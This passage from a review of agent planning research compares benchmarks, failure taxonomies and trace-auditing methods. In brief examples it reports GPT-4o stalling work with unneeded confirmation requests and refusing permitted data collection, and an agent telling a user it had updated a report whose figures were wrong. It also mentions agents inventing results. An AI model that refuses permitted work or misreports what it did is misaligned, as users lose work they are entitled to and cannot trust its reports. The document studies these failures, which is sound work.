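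Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead located the first fault in each failed plan. They described 50 tasks to four models in ordinary language and checked the resulting plans against a hidden PDDL model. Three of the five domains were classic puzzles, and the other two involved assigning traffic to computer servers and patients to hospital beds. In 89% of the failed plans for solvable tasks, at least one action's preconditions did not hold, as in the truck example. Much less often, every action was possible but the plan missed the goal. This happened in 2.5% to 9% of plans, depending on how the researchers prompted the model.

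The same models did worse as agents that acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time. The best success rate fell from 77.5% to 40.0%. An agent could have matched the earlier result by reading the task, writing a full plan and then carrying it out, so the environment doesn't explain the drop. Agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. About two-thirds of the runs ended because the agent tried an impossible action.

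That last rule is harsher than a real command line, which usually returns an error and lets the agent try again. The models were also old. The researchers chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 because they don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, while GPT-5 solved ten times as many. The success rates and the tendency to act without looking need retesting on current models.

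### The Agent Planning Benchmark

Most of what people ask agents to do has no PDDL model. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 4,209 cases in 22 categories that include spreadsheets, travel planning and graphic design. Some cases contain images or video. The researchers took the material from five existing datasets and from real traffic on a public agent platform, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make many of the requests longer and more complex. They tested 12 models released by the end of 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three Gemini models, and six open-weight models from the Qwen and InternVL families.

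The benchmark has two main tasks. In 1,109 whole-plan cases, the model receives a request and a list of tools, and writes a complete plan. The plan names each tool in order, describes its inputs and gives a reason for using it. In 900 step-by-step cases, the model receives the first part of a recorded trace, including what the tools returned, and predicts the next one, two or three actions. Neither task runs the tools, so a network fault can't make a good plan fail.

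An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each answer as correct or incorrect and flags six types of error. An answer can contain several. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the 12 models.

| Error | What it means | Whole plans | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | Misinterprets what the user wants | 0.3–7.8% | 3.0–9.0% |
| Incompleteness | Omits part of the task, or stops too early | 2.9–47.9% | 0.8–4.4% |
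| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4–50.0% | 3.9–20.3% |
| Logic error | Lacks a prerequisite, has an impossible order or reasons in a circle | 6.3–45.1% | 12.7–44.3% |
| Tool use | Misunderstands what a tool does or needs | 2.3–25.6% | 7.0–27.0% |
| Hallucination | Relies on invented facts, tools or results | 2.7–32.8% | 0.0–2.6% |

In one case of a logic error, a user wants to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus any extra cars needed to give each nephew the same number. GPT-5 plans to count the cars, work out how many extra to buy, and then calculate the price from the original count. If the picture showed seven cars, the user would need nine, but the plan would give the price of seven. The request is clear and the plan contains the right number, so an auditor can find the error without asking the user.

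### How far to trust the judge

The benchmark does not list each action's preconditions and effects, a limitation that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also point out, so its error rates depend on the judge. Sun and colleagues compared the judge with their own labels on 720 answers. It agreed with them on whether the answer was correct 92.2% of the time when it had a reference solution and 80.8% of the time when it did not. New requests have no reference solution, so an auditor should expect agreement closer to the lower figure.

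The judge only occasionally rejected valid plans because they took a different route from the reference solution. It agreed with the researchers on 92.6% of the 54 correct answers that differed from the reference and 98.1% of the 213 that followed it.

The judge overrated most models, but by different amounts. It gave InternVL3.5-30B a correctness rate 8.3 points higher than the researchers did, and GPT-5 a rate 1.7 points lower. Gemini 3 Pro, the model used as the judge, rated its own answers 3.3 points higher than the researchers did. GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro on this sample by 8.4 points under the researchers' labels, but by 3.3 under the judge's. With about 60 answers per model, these biases are only rough estimates, but they make small differences between the top models hard to interpret.

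Across the six error types, the judge and the researchers agreed 89.7% of the time, but this figure is little evidence of how well the judge detects the rarer types. If an error occurs in 3% of answers, a judge that never flagged it would agree with the human labels 97% of the time. The rates for common errors, such as logic errors, are probably more reliable than those for goal understanding.

### Reading the error rates

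Logic errors were the most common type in step-by-step cases for all 12 models. In whole plans, constraint violations were the most common type for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which more often left out part of the task. GPT-5 made logic errors in 6.3% of whole plans, the lowest rate of any model, but broke a constraint in 16.4% of whole plans.

The boundary between these two types isn't sharp. In the server tasks of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for instance, a server must have spare capacity before it can take more traffic. A plan that overloads a server has an unmet precondition, but a judge could equally say it violates a constraint. Differences between studies in the share of "logic errors" may partly reflect how each study classifies such rules.

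Goal-understanding errors were rare, at no more than 9.0% for any model, whereas misread intent appeared in 27% of the disputes between developers and coding agents in the previous section. The explicit requests in Sun and colleagues' cases help to explain the gap. Claude wrote long requests that spell out each part of the job, and when the researchers turned recorded traces into whole-plan cases, they had Claude add information that the user had originally revealed only during the task. This explicitness makes the cases a good test of planning, but it also means they can't show how often agents misread ordinary requests.

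The two columns of the table aren't directly comparable either. In step-by-step cases, Sun and colleagues told the judge to count even a potential error as an error and to resolve doubts against the model. For whole plans, they told it to check whether the plan would solve the task. GPT-5's rate of logic errors was 16.3% in step-by-step cases and 6.3% in whole plans, and the difference probably comes more from these instructions than from GPT-5.

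All the percentages in the table need retesting on newer models, because the newest ones in the benchmark are about a year old. GPT-5 already did far better than GPT-4o, which made logic errors in 36.4% of whole plans.

### Longer plans

To compare the two tasks more fairly, Sun and colleagues ran both on the same 300 cases. All 12 models did better at predicting one next step than at writing the whole plan, even though the next-step task was marked more strictly. The gap averaged 33.9 points and ranged from 5.3 for Gemini 3 Pro to 53.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B. The weaker models could often choose a sensible next action when given the tools' results, but could rarely write a complete plan in advance.

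Task length also affected the models differently. GPT-5 got between 73% and 78% of whole plans right, whether the task took fewer than six steps or more than 20. GPT-4o fell from 36% on the shortest tasks to 4% on the longest. GPT-5 still made more logic errors in long plans, with two in its 36 shortest and nine in its 52 longest.

In the step-by-step task, every model became less accurate as it had to predict more actions at once. Sun and colleagues conclude that models are better at reacting to the latest result than at keeping several future actions consistent. But compounding errors may explain much of the drop. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each action right, it will get three in a row right about 73% of the time (0.9³). The last column below shows the same calculation for each model's one-step score.

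| Model | One action | Two actions | Three actions | One-action score cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 77.7% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 83.7% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60.3% | 35.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |

The calculated score is within about six points of the real three-action score for all 12 models. The scores therefore show little sign of a weakness in looking ahead beyond the greater chance of error that comes with more actions.

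The same arithmetic greatly underestimates accuracy on whole plans. If GPT-5 had an independent 87.3% chance of getting each step right, it would get a 12-step plan, about average for the benchmark, right only about 20% of the time. It got 80.0% of the matching whole plans right. More lenient grading of whole plans probably explains much of the difference. A plan also only has to describe a tool's inputs, whereas a predicted action has to supply them exactly.

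### Irrelevant and broken tools

An agent usually has more tools than a task requires. Sun and colleagues took 150 whole-plan cases and added two to ten tools that seemed to fit the subject but could not help with the request. The share of correct plans fell most for GPT-5, from 77.3% to 55.4%. It fell by 12.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Step-by-step decisions were less affected, with a drop of 6.7 points for GPT-5 and none for several models.

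Part of GPT-5's fall comes from a strict rule. The judge had a list of the added tools and had to fail any plan that used one, even if it did no harm. In one case about clownfish living outside their native waters, GPT-5's plan queried the right database of species sightings, as it had before, but also looked the fish up in an added tool for marine taxonomy. The plan failed because of that lookup, though a user might have seen it as only a few wasted seconds.

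GPT-5 used added tools 115 times in 750 whole-plan cases, more than any other model. Even if each use spoiled a different plan, that would explain only about 15 of the 22 points. The remainder suggests that the longer tool list also made its plans worse in other ways, though variation between runs may have contributed. Researchers need to test whether current models are as easily distracted, preferably with a judge that separates needless calls from harmful ones.

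Adding useful tools can also lead to planning errors. In another test, the researchers took tasks that five leading models had all planned correctly, gave every tool a price, and added cheaper combined tools along with some poor ones. The models then got 82.5% to 91.2% of the plans right. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected only tasks that every model had just planned correctly.

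To test how models respond to a broken tool, Sun and colleagues replaced a tool's recorded result with an error message and offered a substitute under a different name. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of 300 cases and GPT-5 in 76.3%. GPT-4o switched in only 42.3%, but it found another workable tool in a further 46.3%, which is also correct under the judge's instructions. The researchers still treat its low switching rate as a weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clearer problem, calling the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases.

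### Tasks that have no solution

Sometimes no valid plan exists, and the agent should say so or ask for what is missing. Sun and colleagues used four methods to create 400 impossible cases. The table shows how often models recognised them.

| Why the task is impossible | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements conflict | 60% | 80% |
| A piece of information is missing | 6% | 65% |
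| A necessary tool is missing | 2% | 75% |
| An image or video is missing | 11% | 89% |

All 12 models noticed contradictions more often than missing information, which is unsurprising given how the cases are worded. A contradictory request states the obstacle. It might require verification by a particular service, for example, and then mention that the service is down. In a case with missing information, the user asks the agent to send a message to "the email address I mentioned during our phone call", and the agent has to notice that it has no record of the call. Models that failed such cases often wrote a normal-looking plan with a placeholder for the missing detail.

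No model did well on all four, so a single score for appropriate refusal would hide where each one fails. GPT-5 detected 89% of missing images but only 40% of missing information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on missing information (65%) and lowest on missing images (11%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected only 16% of missing tools.

Older models did even worse on impossible planning puzzles. In 360 attempts at such puzzles, the four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised that no plan existed only 32 times, or 8.9%. Thirteen of these came from a single puzzle about moving balls, in which neither gripper could pick one up. The models almost always produced a plan whether or not one existed, and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

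These rates are among the results that most need retesting. The later HiL-Bench rankings showed that newer models ask for missing details much more reliably when their instructions tell them to, but a model that does this well may still overlook a missing tool or image. A new test should also include solvable tasks, because a model could score 100% on impossible ones by refusing everything.

### Do repairs confirm the diagnoses?

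A label such as "logic error" is more convincing if acting on it fixes the plan. Sun and colleagues tested this with the six open-weight models. Each model wrote an answer, received a critique and revised the answer. The critic was either the model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, and worked with or without the list of six error types.

| Critic | Error types supplied | Change in correct whole plans | Change in correct next steps |
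|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | No | −4.7 to +6.7 points | −11.3 to +0.7 points |
| The model itself | Yes | +12.7 to +29.3 | −16.7 to 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | +3.3 to +26.7 | 0.0 to +8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | +25.3 to +38.0 | +0.7 to +9.3 |

InternVL3.5-241B gained the most. Its share of correct whole plans rose from 22% to 60% with Claude's critique and the error types, and to 43% with the critique alone. In one whole-plan case, a user wanted to compress some files and send them to a contact. The first plan was to open folders with a single click, which often only selects them, and type into a search bar that the menu didn't have. The critique identified both mistakes, and the revised plan was correct.

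When models revised their own choice of a single next step, their scores fell in ten of 12 comparisons and rose in one. For example, a model comparing scientists' predictions about AI had correctly planned to use a tool to convert phrases such as "5–15 years" into numbers. On reflection, it decided to skip the conversion to save time. This introduced an error, because the revised step went straight to the final calculation with figures that no tool had produced.

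The gains on whole plans are large, but they don't prove that the diagnoses were right. The judge marks plans against the same six error types, so a model given the list also gets the judge's marking criteria. Claude may also have contributed its own ideas about how to do the task. The experiment covered only six open-weight models, so the finding that self-revision harms next steps may not hold for current models, many of which already check their work before answering.

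A second experiment avoids part of this problem by running the plans. Sun and colleagues used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, two benchmarks in which agents use tools during a conversation. GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote plans. Gemini 3 Pro graded each plan, flagged its error types and explained its faults, and the model that wrote the plan revised it once. The researchers ran the original and revised plans under the same conditions.

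The revised plans worked better in all six comparisons. On ToolSandbox, the score for how closely a run matched the expected course rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points. On τ²-bench, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The critiques evidently contained something useful, since these scores measure what the agents did, not the judge's opinion of their plans.

But the judge's ratings improved far more than the results did. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge rated correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, while the model's average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.69. Some of the faults the judge found may have been harmless, or the agents may have worked around them during the run. Other failures probably came from mistakes in carrying out the plan, which a better plan can't prevent.

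The critic could also see the benchmark's hidden solution or success criteria, which an auditor of real traces would not have. Its instructions forbade it to reveal them, but describing a fault can still give away part of the answer. For example, telling a model that its plan never checks whether a customer is eligible for a refund more or less tells it what to add. The experiment also had no group that revised its plans after an uninformative or deliberately wrong critique, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from an accurate diagnosis and how much from a second attempt.

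## Which errors are most common in collections of failed runs?

Designers of planning benchmarks remove most causes of failure other than bad plans. In an ordinary failed run, the agent may also have misread the request, repeated a command until its budget ran out, or accepted a wrong answer. Several research groups have collected such runs and labelled what went wrong, but most of the percentages they report measure different things and so can't be compared directly.

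### Three rates from the same ten runs

Suppose an auditor has ten failed runs and lists the errors in each, in the order they happened:

| Runs | Errors, in order |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Planning, tool use, repetition, faulty check of the result |
| 4–6 | Misreading, planning |
| 7–10 | Tool use, repetition, faulty check of the result |

Six of the ten runs (60%) contain a planning error, but a planning error came first in only three (30%). Planning errors make up six of the 30 errors across all the runs (20%). A paper could report any of these percentages as its rate of planning errors.

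The 20% is the most fragile, because it depends on what else the auditor writes down. If the auditor stopped recording repetition, it would rise to 26% (6 of 23) although nothing in the runs had changed. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, is explicit about using this kind of figure. If N(m, c) is the number of times model m received label c, the reported share is

P(m, c) = N(m, c) / Σ N(m, k), summed over all labels k.

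A run with three different labels therefore counts three times. This matters a great deal for collections with many errors per run, such as *TRAIL* (2025), which has 841 errors in 148 traces.

The three rates don't show how often an agent plans badly in general, because they exclude successful runs. If the same agent had also completed 90 other tasks with sound plans, only 6% of its runs would contain a planning error.

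### MAST and its 14 failure modes

The best-known set of labels is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it for systems that divide a task among several agents. They derived the labels from a close reading of 150 traces. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, most of them running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

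| Category | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps 15.7%, not knowing when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task specification 11.8%, losing the conversation history 2.8%, disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against the stated reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent 1.9%, withholding information 0.8% |
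| Verification (23.5%) | Checking the result wrongly 9.1%, checking it partly or not at all 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they count labels and not runs. Some of the labelled runs also seem to have succeeded.

MAST has no label for a misread request or for an illogical plan. An agent that disobeys the task specification may have misunderstood it or ignored it. Acting against the stated reasoning isn't necessarily a logic error, because the reasoning may have been sound and the action wrong. Misreadings would account for 26.0% of the labels if they caused every disobeyed specification, every drift off the task and every failure to ask a needed question, which is unlikely. Tang and colleagues found a similar figure, 26.95%, in coding sessions, but the match is a coincidence because theirs is a share of disputes with developers.

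### The same labels applied to IT outages

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 runs from ITBench, a benchmark of IT work. The agent had to find the cause of a software outage from logs, alerts and measurements. It worked alone, so labels about communication between agents fit these runs less well.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) apparently analysed the same runs and compared the failed ones with the successful ones. The table combines figures from both studies.

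| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall (share of true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Different failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Failed runs with a wrong check of the result | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Successful runs with a wrong check of the result | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Wrong checks make up 9.1% of the labels in the original MAST data but appear in 66% to 94% of failed runs here. Most of that difference could come from counting runs instead of labels, so it isn't evidence that these agents are worse at checking their work.

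Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more informative than the percentages alone, because a common label can describe ordinary work. Repetition is the most common label in the MAST data, yet Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Someone investigating an outage often has to query the same measurement twice to see whether a service is recovering.

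Wrong checks distinguish failed runs from successful ones much better, but this is partly true by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it must have checked it wrongly. The check may have been the last chance to catch an error that began much earlier. Sebin and colleagues list wrong checks both among the fatal failures and among those an agent can recover from.

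They also describe Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, as typically failing because of one isolated problem, but its failed runs contained 2.6 different problems on average. They say that errors in GPT-OSS-120B's runs cascade, with an early mismatch leading to later ones. Its average of 5.3 different problems per failed run is consistent with cascading errors, but also with many unrelated mistakes.

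The weaker models very often acted against their stated reasoning. This happened in 92% of Kimi K2's failures and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. Kimi K2 often identified the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command, so an auditor who graded only its written plans would miss much of what went wrong. Strong models also departed from their plans. Jha and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its stated investigation plan more than half the time. Sometimes agents had decided too early that they had found the cause.

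Faulty inference from evidence seems to have been a smaller problem. Agents often failed to fetch the data that would have revealed the cause, but they seldom ignored it once they had it. Jha and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is discovery, not reasoning. However, deciding what to look at next is part of planning. When the researchers reordered the investigation to lead from symptoms to causes, without adding information, the models' scores for consistently correct diagnoses rose by 14% to 70%.

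The paper also presents a breakdown of all 14 failure modes as if it came from the IT runs. Every figure matches the original MAST shares to the decimal, so the breakdown isn't good evidence of a replication.

### Counting only the first failure

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, label each failed run once, at the first subtask the agent got wrong, and disregard slips that the agent corrected without affecting the result. They collected 142 failed runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The tasks involved airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. GPT-4.1 had 53 of the failures:

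| First failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a wrong result from tool output | 14 | 26% |
| Did not find the necessary information | 13 | 25% |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 23% |
| Did not follow the user's instruction | 7 | 13% |
| Misapplied a rule, such as an airline's change policy | 4 | 8% |
| Lost track of where it was, such as the current folder | 3 | 6% |

The first row is the closest thing in these collections to a measured rate of logic errors. In one case, an agent gathered all the handling times for customer complaints but miscalculated the average. When the researchers gave the model only the essential data, it consistently got such operations right, and they attribute the errors to clutter in the agent's context. Misapplied rules are often faulty inferences too, and including them raises the share to 34%.

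The fourth row includes both misread and disobeyed instructions. For example, an agent asked to create a file with particular content filled it with its own interpretation of that content. All seven failures in this row come from the file tasks, and ten of the 13 failures to find information come from the medical tasks, so a different mix of benchmarks would have produced a different ranking. Raising the limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task would also have removed some of the 12 runs in the third row from the table or moved them to another row.

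It's debatable whether the medical failures were the agent's errors. The tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and the agent often didn't know this. Rahman and colleagues count a decision as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, so they might not blame an agent that had no sign that data was missing. Song and colleagues changed the tool to report how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved, and all ten failures of this kind disappeared. Four medical runs then failed by running out of budget instead.

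Similar changes to the tools for the other tasks reduced GPT-4.1's failures from 53 to 32. Failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11, and their share rose from 13% to 34%. Runs that used to fail early now lasted long enough to fail in another way. The researchers didn't change the model, so it hadn't become worse at following instructions. In the invented ten runs, correcting only the misreadings in runs 4 to 6 would make a planning error the first error in 60% of the runs instead of 30%.

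### Where planning ends and something else begins

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) gave 34 short programming tasks to three multi-agent frameworks, with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini as the model. The tasks involved collecting data from websites, analysing data and handling files. Of 204 runs, 104 failed, and three of the researchers sorted the failures into 19 causes under planning, execution and the final response. Planning failures include illogical or unsuitable steps, sub-tasks that the other agents can't carry out, and endless repetition of a failed sub-task. The researchers illustrate the most frequent cause in each phase but give no counts, so we can't tell what share of the failures came from planning.

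In their example of a planning failure, the user had specified a linear analysis, but the planner unnecessarily asked for confirmation before using one, and the work stopped. MAST has a label for the opposite error, failing to ask a question when one is needed. The two labels are compatible, but an auditor can apply either only after deciding whether the request had already settled the point. GPT-4o failed in 56 of its 102 runs and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 48, partly because GPT-4o asked for more confirmations and refused to collect data from some websites.

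Lu and colleagues class repetition as a planning error, while MAST puts it under system design. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, puts repetition and early stopping under "reasoning-and-planning errors". Under that definition, 21.9% of the MAST labels would move into reasoning and planning without anyone checking for a bad inference. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) treats repetition and early stopping as control-flow failures, separate from reasoning.

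An omitted step is even harder to classify. In the calendar example, an agent might know that both people have to be free but never open Ana's calendar. It has then left out a prerequisite, which is a logic error. Song and colleagues would probably call the same omission a failure to find information. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has a category called "insufficient inspection" for agents that skip important context in a spreadsheet, and classes it, like misunderstanding the task, as a failure of comprehension.

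*ACCORD* (2026) has some of the clearest boundaries between error types. It counts an error as a reasoning error only if the agent had seen all the information it needed and then went wrong in its logic, matching or arithmetic. A separate label covers misinterpretation, such as mistaking the scope of an instruction or who is supposed to act. Other labels cover information that the agent never fetched, or fetched and overlooked. By contrast, *AgentRx* (2026) has a single category for both pursuing the wrong goal and breaking an important constraint through misunderstanding.

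*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, is the newest of the general taxonomies and covers the most runs, about 10,000 from four benchmarks. Presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, it sorts failures into three groups: a faulty plan or action, poor monitoring of progress, and wrong evaluation of the outcome. It found that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, but the abstract gives no share for any group. Three of the seven models were versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a simple average over all the runs would probably overstate the errors of the large models that most people use.

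### Why the percentages can't be combined

| Study | Tasks and models | Unit counted | Share for planning, reasoning or misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Benchmarks in seven multi-agent frameworks; mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All labels | No separate category; acting against reasoning 13.2% |
| Sebin and colleagues | IT outages; Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B | Runs, with several labels allowed | No separate category; acting against reasoning 31% to 94%, by model |
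| Song and colleagues | Bookings, orders, files, customer and medical records; GPT-4.1 (the shares shown), GPT-4.1 mini, o3 | First failure in each run | Wrong results from tool output 26%; instructions not followed 13% |
| Lu and colleagues | 34 programming tasks; GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Failed runs | Planning is one of three phases; no shares |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Four agent benchmarks; seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5 | Runs | Plan and action failures share one group; no shares in the abstract |

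An average of the last column would be meaningless because the figures count different things. The 13.2% for acting against reasoning is a share of labels, while the 13% for instructions not followed is a share of first failures, and they describe different behaviour. Sun and colleagues count errors in written plans, and Tang and colleagues count disputes with users.

Some failed runs don't yield a usable label. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), LLM agents reviewed 500 failed runs from four benchmarks. They assigned at least one of five labels to 224 runs, found only other problems in 129, and could not assess 147. A label assigned to 100 runs would have a rate of 20% among all the runs, 28% among those the reviewers could assess, and 45% among those with a label. The sample contains 125 runs from each benchmark, although one had 2,318 failures to draw from and another had 365.

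Misreadings are also likely to be rarer in these collections than in everyday use, because benchmark requests are usually more explicit than real ones.

### A synthesis of 27 papers

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) looked for patterns across 27 papers published between 2023 and 2026. They merged more than 60 named types of error into six groups: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the benchmarks. They didn't calculate a combined error rate. They concluded that failures multiply as tasks get longer, that skill at single steps doesn't guarantee success on whole tasks, and that adding agents, tools or computation only sometimes helps.

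Their figures for MAST come from an early version of the paper, which attributed about 42% of failures to specification and system design, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to verification. The later version gives 44%, 32% and 24%. The three categories rank in the same order in both versions, so the difference matters little.

A bigger problem is that they use MAST as independent support for the six groups. They match MAST's verification category partly to their own group for faulty benchmarks, but that category is about agents that fail to check their work. A faulty benchmark is an error by the people who built the test.

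They also suggest that errors in tool calls lie mostly in function names and parameters and less in understanding the task. ToolScan, one of their main sources for tool errors, has seven error types, including missing calls, wrong argument values and invented function names. All seven describe the calls themselves, so an agent that misread the request and then made flawless calls would show no error. We therefore can't tell from a list like this whether misunderstanding is rare.

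The basic claim about long tasks is right, but Albayaydh and colleagues also say that success falls faster than a constant risk of error would predict. They cite the evaluation group METR, which found that models from early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of over four hours. A constant risk can produce nearly the same result. Four hours contains 60 four-minute stretches, and a model with a 96% chance of getting through each one would get through all 60 about 9% of the time (0.96⁶⁰). With a 99% chance, it would succeed 55% of the time, so whether success falls faster than a constant risk predicts depends on what "almost always" means. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy over three actions was close to the cube of accuracy on one, which also fits a constant risk, though only over a very short span.

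### What the counts do support

Missing information is the most consistent problem. It accounts for a quarter of GPT-4.1's first failures in the Aegis data, and it was a major obstacle in the IT outages. In SpreadsheetBench 2, each failed run of Claude Opus 4.6 had a single main cause, most often insufficient inspection or choosing the wrong cells. An auditor who checks a trace only for invalid inferences will therefore miss many failures, because the decisive mistake may be that the agent never opened a file.

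Logic errors in the narrow sense are common but don't account for most failures. The best estimate is that they made up 26% to 34% of GPT-4.1's first failures, but it comes from only 53 runs of a model that is well over a year old. No comparable estimate exists for misread intent, because the 13% for instructions not followed includes disobedience as well as misreading and comes entirely from file tasks.

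Evidence on more recent models is narrower. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines failures in two puzzle environments, with models that include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. One part of the system sets sub-goals and another carries them out. In 85.0% of the failures, the two parts made incompatible judgements about the state of the puzzle, and in 31.1% the actions did not pursue the assigned sub-goal. Only 8.4% came from weak planning or execution without either of these problems. The three figures add up to 124.5%, so at least 24.5% of the failures involved both problems.

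These numbers suggest that strong models can still fail because they misunderstand the situation, even when they can plan the task. But one of the GPT-5.6 models assigned the labels, and disagreements can arise more easily in a system with a separate planner and executor.

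## How do people and models read a trace for errors?

Every rate in the previous section depends on people or models reading traces and labelling the errors. Careful auditors, whether people or models, work in much the same way. They put the log into a standard form, write down what the user wanted, check each step against a list of error types, quote the evidence, rate the error's impact, and have a second reader test the finding.

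### An audit step by step

Agent frameworks log their work in different formats, so an auditor first converts the log into a common one. *AgentRx* turns every log into a numbered sequence of steps, with fields for the agent that acted, the tool it called and the result. *TRAIL* uses OpenTelemetry, a standard for software logs that divides a run into spans, such as a single call to a model or a tool. Two readers need fixed labels for places in the trace to tell whether they have found the same error.

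The auditor then writes down the user's goal and constraints, preferably in the user's own words. In the calendar run, the user asked for "our next free afternoon". Copying that phrase may lead the auditor to wonder who "our" refers to. That word is the only clue to the error in step 1, and it would be lost if the auditor shortened the request to "find a free afternoon".

Next, the auditor reads the steps in order and compares each one with the list of error types. A finding should quote the part of the log that supports it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that told its user it had updated a spending report. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48. Readers can confirm the error in seconds if the finding quotes both figures.

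Showing that something never happened takes more work. A keyword search may find nothing only because the auditor chose the wrong keyword. Sauron, an auditing system built by Sanayei and colleagues, accepts the claim that an agent never called a tool only after checking every recorded call.

The auditor also rates each error's impact, because a simple count would give a misplaced bracket the same weight as an invented result. *TRAIL* rates impact as low, medium or high. Errors in the agent's output are its most common group, and about 44% of them have a low impact.

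Finally, a second reader tests the finding. A second pass over Tang and colleagues' coding sessions rejected almost half of the flagged episodes. Ideally, the second reader doesn't see the first one's reasoning, which may be persuasive but wrong. In Sauron, one model proposes claims, and a separate model call checks each claim against the passage it cites, without seeing anything else. Without that check, Sauron's F1 score on a set of 860 criteria fell from 0.96 to 0.93, and its cost fell by about a third. But a reader who sees only the findings can't catch errors that the first reader missed.

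An audit of the calendar run might produce these two entries:

| | Step 1 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The request says "our next free afternoon"; the agent opens one calendar | The search covers client events; the agent writes "Friday afternoon is free" |
| Error type | Misunderstood or underspecified intent | Misinterpreted tool output |
| Impact | High if Ana is busy on Friday | High if the user has another event on Friday |
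| Question for the second reader | Who did the user mean by "our"? | Does the search result rule out other events? |

Only the user can answer the question about step 1.

### Labelling every error in 148 traces

*TRAIL* (May 2025) shows how much work such an audit takes. Its 148 traces include 117 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and 31 from SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix bugs in real software. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging checked the spans one by one. They found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

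Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the errors, or 42%. These rates aren't natural, because the researchers provoked errors in the SWE-bench traces by adding rules to the agent's prompt, including limits on how much it could print. In one trace, the agent printed a whole output despite a 500-character limit, and the annotators recorded an error that would not have existed without the rule. The SWE-bench traces contain about three in ten of the errors, so the added rules can't account for most of the total.

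An annotator needed about 30 minutes for a GAIA trace and 40 for a SWE-bench trace. Four rounds of checking brought the total to roughly 110 minutes per GAIA trace and 120 per SWE-bench trace. At that rate, the whole collection would take about 277 hours.

In a sample of 63 traces, reviewers changed the labels on 5.3% of the GAIA spans and 5.6% of the SWE-bench spans. The researchers take this as a sign of high agreement, but agreement between two people who labelled the traces independently would be stronger evidence, because a reviewer who sees an existing label may just accept it. Most spans also contain no error, so there is little to disagree about. If all the changes were to spans with errors, the reviewers would have changed nearly a fifth of those spans. They most often changed labels for excessive tool use and invented statements.

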